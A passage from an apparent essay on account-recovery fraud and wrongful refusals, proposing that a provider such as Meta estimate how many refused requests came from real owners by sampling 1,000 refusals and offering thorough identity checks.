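- how many refused people later prove that they own the account;
- how much a theft and a refusal typically cost the owner.

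The third figure is the hardest to obtain, because a provider that refuses a request usually never learns who made it. It could estimate the figure by picking, say, 1,000 refused requests at random and offering each person a thorough check, such as a video interview with identity documents and questions about the account's history. If 600 proved ownership, at least about 60% of all refusals would be mistakes, assuming no impostor passed. The other 400 would include thieves, but also owners who had given up or didn't want to show a passport. Meta could do this before it brings back its support tool, sampling people whose only failure was that their new address didn't match the one on file.
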